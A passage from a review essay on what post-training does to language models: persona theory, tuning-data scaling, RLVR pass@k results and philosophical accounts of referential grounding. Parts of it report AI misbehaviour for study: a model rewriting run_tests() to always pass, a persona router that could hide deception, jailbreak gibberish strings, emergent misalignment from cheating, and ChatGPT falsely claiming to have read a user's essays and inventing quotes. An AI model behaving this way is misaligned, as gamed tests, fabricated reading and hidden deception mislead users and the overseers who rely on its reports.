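If h·v is already above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula raises h·v to τ. Applying the formula to several layers at once reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four benchmarks. But distance from the Assistant doesn't determine whether a character is harmful. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

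### Mistakes that people would not make

Marks and colleagues list behaviour that doesn't resemble any human character, which they call "complicating evidence". A model with advanced mathematical abilities may state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised. Near-gibberish strings can get a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, although it isn't obvious why they would change what kind of person the Assistant seems to be.

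Their explanation is that the model is simulating the Assistant badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the right temperature. The gibberish strings disrupt the simulation by exploiting faults in the network. This explanation is plausible in each case, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour counts as poor simulation, few observations can count against it.

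Marks and colleagues also accept that a model can drop the character altogether. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the text "{prompt}", a placeholder common in software, the model continued a Python script instead of answering as the Assistant.

### Whether anything besides the persona has aims

Even if the Assistant explains most of a chatbot's behaviour, something else in the network might also pursue goals. Marks and colleagues leave this question open and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own goals. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. An intermediate view is that the network contains a router, a simple mechanism that learns to switch between characters in whatever way training rewards.

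A router that chooses which character a model plays could deceive people even if none of the characters lied. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob when asked about those Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know, so checking only whether the characters are honest would not reveal the deception.

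One experiment shows the Assistant's preferences affecting text that is supposed to come from the user. The model completes an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides whether Claude will get a harmless probability problem or a request to help poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

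Tuning evidently changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The model itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. The model may also have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other behaviour counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. An agent with constant goals of its own would presumably show some sign of them in that continuation, unless it was hiding them.

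### Reinforcement learning without a matching character

Demonstrations come from people or from models trained on human text, so some human-like character usually fits them. Reinforcement learning, however, can reward behaviour that no human-like character would show. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the persona theory one of the most useful so far, but warns that much of the serious risk from advanced AI may come from post-training. Reinforcement learning can also reward cheating as highly as honest work. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model writes code that a function called `run_tests()` will check. The model earns the maximum reward if it solves the problem, but also if it writes its own version of the function that never reports an error.

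Marks and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. For example, networks that started from random values and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. They expect chatbots to be different because a base model can already simulate people pursuing goals, and adapting this ability should be easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They concede that much longer post-training could weaken the argument. They have the impression that the theory predicted behaviour at least as well after developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but they offer no measurement of this.

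So far, the evidence from reinforcement learning partly supports the persona view. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning on reasoning models as well as after supervised tuning. In Anthropic's experiment, learning to cheat also changed how the model behaved elsewhere, as it would if the Assistant had become a worse character. Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, suspects that personas account for most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour. But in an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, he said that attempts to exploit a reward might reflect a drive that isn't fully part of the Assistant.

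*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a tuned model can distinguish its own writing from that of people and other models after only a sentence or two, and cites earlier work in which base models failed to recognise their own text. Pretraining offered no obvious character from which to copy this ability, because the data could not have described the style of a model that didn't yet exist. Supporters of the persona view can reply that the model has learned a new fact about the Assistant, as it did when it learned the syntax for tools.

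*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models choose goals differently from people when directing their own learning, and that telling the models to act as human participants made little difference. If tuned models could readily take on any human character, the instruction should have had more effect. However, the experiment didn't compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so the difference from people could also come from a limited ability to simulate how they learn.

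## The view that tuning adds abilities

The superficial alignment hypothesis and the persona selection model both hold that tuning draws mainly on what a model learned in pretraining. On the simplest reading, a little tuning should bring a model close to its best performance, and further tuning should hardly help. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) by tuning base models on more and more examples and scoring them on tasks with right and wrong answers.

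### More examples and better scores

The researchers used models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were school maths, coding, following precise instructions, and multihop questions, which take more than one step to answer. One multihop question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. For each task, they tuned copies of a model on 100, 500, 1,000 or more examples, up to 7,500 for maths.

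Scores rose with the number of examples roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6, so a model that scored 20% after 100 examples would score 32% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000. This pattern can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. The pattern was most regular for maths, coding and multihop questions, and larger models gained more from extra examples than smaller ones.

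The researchers also tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and other copies on 1,000 examples each of the task itself. GPT-4o then chose the better of the two replies to each test question. Some pairs were draws, so the preferences don't add up to 100%.

| Test | Correct after LIMA data | Correct after task data | GPT-4o preferred LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred task model |
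|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In maths, GPT-4o nearly always preferred the model that was wrong more often. LIMA's own evidence came from preferences of this kind.

Some of the gap in accuracy could still come from formatting, since the task examples also show where to put the final answer. To check, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes in the wrong answers. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. This is good evidence that the later gains didn't come from better formatting. It doesn't show whether the model was learning to reason better or to use its existing abilities more reliably, and the researchers allow for both.

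### Facts newer than the base model

Facts are easier to trace, because a model can't have learned in pretraining about something that happened afterwards. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's knowledge ends, and wrote a direct question and a multihop question about each. For example, one direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the multihop question was who that artist's father is.

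They compared the base model with a version tuned on older multihop questions. They then gave each model the new information, either by tuning it further on the events or by adding a sentence to the prompt. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers to direct questions, then to multihop questions.

| Model | No new information | Tuned on the events | Event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
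| Base model | 8, 12 | 65, 37 | 49, 34 |
| Tuned on multihop questions | 32, 27 | 81, 55 | 86, 71 |

Tuning can evidently add facts. The base model's score rose from 12% to 37% on multihop questions it hadn't trained on. Scores on the direct questions mostly measure memory, because those questions were in the training data.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model both to absorb new knowledge and to use it. The table supports the second claim better than the first. Tuning on the events raised the multihop score by nearly the same amount for both models, 25 points for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-tuned one. Putting the event in the prompt instead raised the base model's score by 22 points and the reasoning-tuned model's by 44. Part of the reasoning-tuned model's larger gain came from general practice at answering questions, because a base model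 tuned on LIMA's examples scored 48% on multihop questions with the event in the prompt.

### Changing only the output layer

Another way to separate style from ability is to limit which part of the network can change. The output layer, a final matrix, converts the previous layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) call "superficial" whatever a model can gain from changes to this layer alone. Such changes affect only which token the model picks at the end, not how earlier layers combine information from different parts of the text.

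They kept those lower layers of Llama 2 fixed and trained a correction, ΔW, to the output layer:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

Training adjusted ΔW to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to those of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's tuned version. Higher is better for the first two tests in the table, and lower for the others. Each cell gives the result for the 7-billion-parameter model, then the 13-billion-parameter one.

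| Test | Base model | New output layer only | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (% correct) | 3.7, 6.6 | 14.0, 22.6 | 23.0, 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA (% true and informative) | 34, 23 | 66, 55 | 68, 71 |
| Toxicity score | 0.77, 0.85 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests | 3.84, 4.34 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

By the researchers' averages, the new output layer produced 58% of the improvement in maths, 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, and all of the improvement in toxicity and safety. Changes deeper in the network account for the remaining 42% in maths and 22% on TruthfulQA. The safety result fits another of their findings. The base and tuned models differed most at the start of a reply, as in Lin's token-by-token comparison, and the new output layer removed almost all of the difference there. Those first tokens often determine whether a reply is a refusal.

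One maths problem shows the limits of the new output layer. Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices without multiplying by the quantities and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly calculated $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. Llama 2 Chat gave the correct total, $694.

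### Style that carries ability

By this definition, the change from $203 to $894 is superficial, even though only the second attempt used the right method. Writing out the steps is a matter of style, but it also gives the model intermediate results to work from, so a change of style can make a correct answer more likely.

Lambert defends style more broadly in "Beyond 'Just Style'", an appendix to his textbook. According to *Lecture 9*, a companion to the book, critics around 2023 dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer". Lambert replies that style is closely tied to the information itself and that people value it for good reason. He gives the example of *Sapiens*, which retells familiar history and became a bestseller. He also points to the tuned Llama 3 models, which did very well on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. People generally credit the models' success to a livelier,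 more succinct personality.

Lambert's main example supports the claim about value more than the claim about ability. He asked two versions of Tülu 3 what RLHF is. The version tuned only on instructions wrote four paragraphs. The version that also went through DPO gave similar information, but with a numbered list, bold headings and sections on applications and challenges. A reader might well find the second reply easier to use, but nothing in it suggests that the model knew more.

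He also acknowledges that developers can focus too much on style. The developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models reported in 2023 that DPO improved people's ratings but lowered benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team chose a final version with better maths, coding and reasoning over versions that did best on chat tests. Developers wouldn't have to make this choice if improving style always improved ability.

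### How much information, and in which layer

Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to scaling results like Raghavendra's by saying that some target scores may need far more information than others. This is fair, but it weakens the hypothesis. The hypothesis could be true of school maths at a target of 70% and false at 95%, in which case tuning would have to supply a lot of information to close the gap.

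They also object to the output-layer test because they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a single matrix can express. When they trained only the output layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on school maths, they got neither a short program nor a high score, and other methods did better on both. A prompt, for instance, changes no parameters but affects the activations in every layer. The 42% left over in maths therefore reflects what one layer couldn't do rather than what the model had yet to learn.

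### Trying the same problem 256 times

Worked solutions in tuning data can teach a model methods from an outside source. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which was used for Olmo 3, doesn't provide worked solutions. The model learns only from its own attempts, which are checked automatically. If the tuned model can then solve problems that its base model can't, it didn't copy the solutions from a teacher.

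A single failed attempt doesn't show that the base model can't solve a problem. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A solution found in 1% of samples has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the number of correct ones, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n.

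Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. In a made-up example, a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50% because the tuned model can no longer solve the second problem.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on maths, coding and problems with images. The tuned models did better when each model had one attempt or a few, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and 821 others.

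| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly fell. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

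The tuned models also solved largely the same problems as before. On the 30 test problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its tuned version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On one subset of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the tuned model solved 20, including 19 that the starting model had also solved.

Less random output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues sampled more randomly from a tuned model to match the variety of the base model's output, the tuned model still fell behind the base model at large k. Adding a small KL penalty did not preserve the range of solvable problems either, as pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

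Distillation, which trains a model on long solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and it beat its base model at every k they tried. Even by their strict measure, then, supervised tuning can add abilities. Their doubts are about reinforcement learning from the model's own attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

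A model can reach the right answer by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Because of this risk, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. They checked six AIME problems that the base model had rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for five of them.

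Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A smaller DeepSeek model judged each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. By the stricter count, the tuned model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended.

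Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the flawed ones reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The algorithm strengthens solutions that score above this average and weakens those that score below it. On average, sound solutions score 0.64 above it and flawed ones 0.16 below, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

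The advantage didn't appear on two easier sets, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. The tuned model also showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems, perhaps because its training had covered only maths with whole-number answers. The judge can also make mistakes, though the researchers read some of the hardest cases to check it. The result therefore shows, for a single pair of models, that RLVR can make sound solutions more common on hard maths problems.

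Other teams reported gains too. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the models had explored much. According to Wen and colleagues, they found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged a loss on pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported improvements at up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting lead on recent coding problems, where lucky guesses are much less likely.

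### Gains and losses behind one total

The decline in pass@256 is a net figure, so a model can solve new problems even as its score falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved.

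They attribute the losses to which problems RLVR trains on. The model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated p is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. With no successful attempts to reinforce, training could only make the failed ones less likely, which left more probability for everything else, including correct solutions.

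A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four of their tests. On three, the difference was less than half a point. On the 2025 AIME, the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. Also, 256 failures don't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

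*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is already right and can do harm when the model gives the right answer only rarely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar consensus but adds that training may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do.

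*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that old skills can yield new results because a long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements at each step multiply. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes a 30-step solution about twice in 100,000 attempts, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. At 95% per step, it succeeds 21% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were practically impossible for it before. Whether this is a new ability or better use of an old one depends on whether "ability" means a single step or a whole solution.

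Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. It treats these features as new and a larger group as already present in the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's output probabilities but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both findings can be true, since a model might gain some features while its representation of arithmetic errors stays the same.

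### From checked answers to human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also trains a model on its own replies, so it has the same difficulty with solutions the model almost never writes. The RLVR results are therefore a reason to doubt that human feedback alone teaches hard new skills, but they don't test this directly. In the maths experiments, Yue and colleagues studied models trained directly from the base model, whereas the classic pipeline first trains the model on demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues tested only supervised tuning and left the effect of human feedback open. Llama 2 Chat was trained with human feedback, but the output-layer test can't separate its effect from that of the demonstrations.

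Measuring pass@k also requires a way to tell which attempts succeed. A program can do this for sums, but not reliably for advice about a difficult conversation with a friend. Even in maths, a chatbot user usually gets one reply per question, so the rise in pass@1 from 10% to 28% matters more to them than the fall in pass@256.

Wen and colleagues' explanation also requires sound reasoning to earn more reward than flawed reasoning. It usually does when a program checks the answer, but it may not when people rate the solution. If raters approved of sound and flawed solutions equally often, training would favour neither. If they preferred a well-presented mistake, as GPT-4o usually did when it compared the two maths models, training would make flawed reasoning more common.

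## The view that human feedback connects words to the world

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that when raters prefer true answers, their preferences can help make a model's words refer to things, as well as making the model more accurate. "Canberra" in a reply would then refer to the city, rather than merely tending to follow "the capital of Australia". This connection between words and things is called referential grounding. It sets this view apart from those about format, character and ability, which concern what a tuned model writes.

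### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar string of characters leads to more strings, and nothing in the dictionary connects any of them to a horse or a river. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to rules, were in the same position, because their symbols had meaning only for the people who read them.

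Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Unlike written symbols, the vectors aren't arbitrary, because training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. But the similarity between the vectors for "river" and "stream" doesn't connect either of them to water. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model's internal states can still have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. For example, if ants crawling on sand happened to trace the word "help", the word would have no intrinsic meaning.

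Bender and Koller use a story about an octopus to argue that a language model's words are like the ants'. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways in place of the other. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail if the castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never connected the word "coconut" with coconuts.

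Language models now give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a harder version in which the castaways may never notice the switch. They set out to show that the outputs of at least some language models have meaning that doesn't depend on the people reading them, even though the octopus's messages in this version still seem to mean something only to the castaways.

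### What makes a state about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière first distinguish five kinds of grounding. Besides the referential and communicative kinds, they list three others:

- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, such as the sight of a football and the feeling of kicking it.
- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
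- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of knowledge, such as the medical rules in an early program for diagnosing infections.

Unlike referential grounding, the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. A mental image of a football still needs some connection to footballs, and the medical rules consist of words. Harnad's own solution, sensorimotor grounding, therefore leaves open how representations connect to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here, but regards the problem as unsolved.

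The theory that Coelho Mollo and Millière use comes from work on how brain states can represent things. On this theory, a state must carry information about a thing to represent it. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire because fire causes it. The system must also use the state for that information. Without this second requirement, every effect in nature would represent its cause.

Second, it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A belief that there is a fire can be mistaken, whereas smoke without fire isn't a mistake. The theory uses history, rather than an interpreter, to explain how a state can be wrong. Hearts make a sound as well as pumping blood, but they still exist because they pump blood. Pumping is therefore their function, and a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution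 favoured cells that responded to edges. If an optical illusion makes these cells fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene. Learning can establish functions in the same way within a single lifetime.

### How text and raters could meet the conditions

Text links words to things because the people who write it live among those things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is connected to things through a similar chain of people.

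One objection is that people who have never seen uranium have seen other metals, and can use that experience to understand a description of it. A model trained only on text has no such experience, so it may be no better off than the person with the Chinese dictionary. A 2026 blog post, *Coelho Mollo and Millière: The Vector Grounding Problem*, concedes that the model's complete dependence on people is a substantial difference. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory requires only that information about uranium reaches the model, which can happen indirectly.

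The harder condition is a standard of correctness that depends on the world. In pretraining, if a web page says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the right prediction, even though the capital is Canberra. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and ask whether training could also give the model an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately.

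Proponents of this view give a simplified example. Judges compare pairs of replies from an instruction-tuned model, considering only which reply is more truthful, and developers train the model on those choices with DPO. Suppose one reply names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney. The judge picks the first reply because Canberra is the capital, and training strengthens whatever in the network led to that reply. After many such comparisons, some internal states persist because the information they carry about the world helped produce true replies. According to the theory, carrying that information is now their function.

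A model can meet this condition and still make many mistakes. If it later answers "Sydney", it has misrepresented Australia, which is possible only if its states have the function of representing Australia. The model's words can therefore have referential grounding without factual grounding. The argument applies only to subjects on which raters have rewarded accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also don't claim that such a model has a mind or understands what it writes. In a comment on their post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This objection mostly misses their argument, which isn't about understanding. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asked the harder question of how a tuned language model differs from simple controllers, such as thermostats, which engineers also adjust until they work properly. If the theory also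 applies to thermostats, having states about the world is a modest achievement. That wouldn't refute the theory, but it would make what human feedback adds less impressive.

### The same parameters with a different history

Because reference depends on training history in this theory, two models with identical parameters can differ in what their words are about. In one of Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiments, an untrained model starts with random parameters that happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot. It would write exactly what the chatbot writes, but they say its words would refer to nothing, because no training had given its states a function. A short period of training could begin to give them one.

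In a second thought experiment, a model is only pretrained but by coincidence ends up with the same parameters as the chatbot. It would lack any grounding that the chatbot gained from human feedback, although no test of their replies could distinguish the two. On this view, the grounding that human feedback adds is not a new ability, so a benchmark can't confirm or refute it. The view is also compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because tuning could teach a model only style and still change what its words are about.

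The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that tuning is too marginal to connect a model's words to the world. Models owe their impressive performance mainly to pretraining, so it would be odd if their words became meaningful only afterwards. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs doesn't settle whether its internal states have meaning. Some simple organisms have meaningful internal states, and a complex system could produce impressive output without any.

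The reply is sound, but Grindrod's point raises another difficulty. If most of a chatbot's internal states formed in pretraining, human feedback didn't create them. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states "persist through this further training" because they carry useful information. Biologists can say the same of hearts, which evolution still maintains long after they first appeared. But a state could also persist because tuning never affected it. To apply the argument to a particular state, researchers would have to show that it contributed to replies that raters rewarded.

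### What pretraining might do alone

In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière based their argument mainly on RLHF and were more tentative about models without it. They suggested that a prompt requiring true answers might supply a standard of correctness for as long as the prompt lasted. They also thought pretraining might be enough in special cases, such as training on records of games. In a footnote, they mentioned Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on moves from games of Othello.

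A revision from June 2025 makes a full, separate argument that pretraining might connect words to the world. There are far more ways of describing a situation than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions. This training might then favour states that track the world, even though it only tests predictions of the next token.

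Othello-GPT became the main evidence for this. Researchers found directions in its activations that recorded whether each square held the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When they changed a square in the activations from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The activations therefore carried information about the board, and the model used it. Training presumably kept these directions because they helped to predict legal moves.

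In Othello, fixed rules determine which moves are legal, so a model that tracks the board can reliably predict which moves may come next. Ordinary text follows the facts much less closely, since people lie, joke and make mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore call the claim about pretraining "more controversial" and limit it to certain subjects. The abstract of the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), says that language models can meet both conditions but doesn't mention any stage of training. In their blog post from the same year, they still call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one and make the case for pretraining "more tentatively".

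Coelho Mollo and Millière have also always held that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. In 2023, they concluded that CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, had no referential grounding, because its training rewarded only correct matches. In the revision, they more cautiously doubt that CLIP could gain any from pretraining. In SayCan, a language model breaks requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's success or failure doesn't train the model. They see more promise in recent robot models whose training does depend on whether their actions work.

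### Truth or approval

The judges in the Canberra example consider only truth. Actual raters choose replies they believe or like, so training might establish the function of winning approval rather than describing the world. The clearest evidence for this worry is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and gave it links to them. ChatGPT called the first essay "a stunning piece", although it had not retrieved the text. When Guinzburg asked whether it was reading her work, it replied that it had read every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. ChatGPT eventually admitted that it had not read one of the essays, but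 it implied that it had read others, which was also false.

One conversation can't show how common such behaviour is. Stone and Stojnić also cite a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots gave more positive feedback on things the user had a stake in, and often abandoned correct answers when challenged or repeated users' mistakes. They also found that non-expert crowd workers, and models trained on their preferences, often preferred a convincing reply that supported a mistaken user to one that corrected the mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within four days because the model agreed with users too readily, and acknowledged that its training had caused the problem.

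Training on human approval can favour agreeing with the user over being accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose users state an opinion in 100 training prompts and are right in 80 of them. In those 80, the accurate reply also agrees with the user, so comparing replies can't favour either tendency. In the other 20, training favours accuracy if raters choose the correct reply in 14 cases, but favours agreement if they choose the agreeable reply in 11, even though users are right in most of the 100 prompts.

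Reinforcement learning can also turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and raters prefer the agreeing response in 11 comparisons out of 20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing response's reward is higher by ln(11/9), or about 0.2. In the ideal solution to the KL-penalised problem, the tuned model then agrees 55% of the time if the penalty weight β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 0.1.

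One reply to this objection is that raters' approval often depends on the facts. Many people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and others can look it up. When a state of the model carries this information, raters approve the answer it helps produce because the information is correct. Raters' knowledge thus helps connect the model to Australia, as does the knowledge of the people who wrote the training text.

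This view works for some questions but doesn't settle which function training has given a model's internal state, since a state that helps the model give true answers may also help it give answers that raters believe. Philosophers have long debated a similar case in biology. Frogs snap at flies, but also at other small, dark, moving objects, so it is unclear whether the cells that trigger the snap represent flies, food or small dark objects. Evolution favoured the cells because they led frogs to food, but they did so by responding to small dark objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries as misguided if we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. But a state's function matters for sycophancy, because a flattering falsehood is a malfunction if the state's function is to track the truth and a success if its function is to win approval.

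A better reply, though it concedes more, is that raters and their opinions are part of the world too. A state that training has kept because it tracks what people believe is about something outside the text, so the model still has referential grounding, though not in the things we expected. When the model writes about Australia, some of the states behind its words would represent what people think about Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this in their blog post, where they suggest that the contents of a model's states may be "partly or fully alien" to human concepts. This reply defends the claim that human feedback connects a model to the world, but not that it connects the word "Canberra" to the city.

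Training with automatically checked answers reduces this uncertainty, because flattery has no effect on a program that checks a sum or runs some code. Coelho Mollo and Millière's reasoning about raters implies that such checks should also give a model's states functions. But the checks mostly cover maths and code, and a model can sometimes earn the reward by tampering with the test. In other cases, another language model chooses between replies, as with many of the comparisons used for Olmo 3. The judging model then partly determines whether those choices depend on the facts or on a polished style.

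Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with raters who check facts and the other with raters who reward agreement. They could then look for internal states that track the facts even when the user is wrong, and alter those states to see whether the replies change, as in the Othello experiments. If only the first copy relied on such states, that would be good evidence that the raters' standard had shaped what the states do. Someone who rejects the historical theory of representation could accept these findings and still deny that the states were about anything.

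### Demonstrations without reinforcement

Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that instruction tuning alone might also be enough to connect words to the world. A model can follow many instructions properly only by getting the facts right. If a contractor writes "Canberra" in a demonstration because it is the capital of Australia, training strengthens the internal states that lead the model to the same answer.

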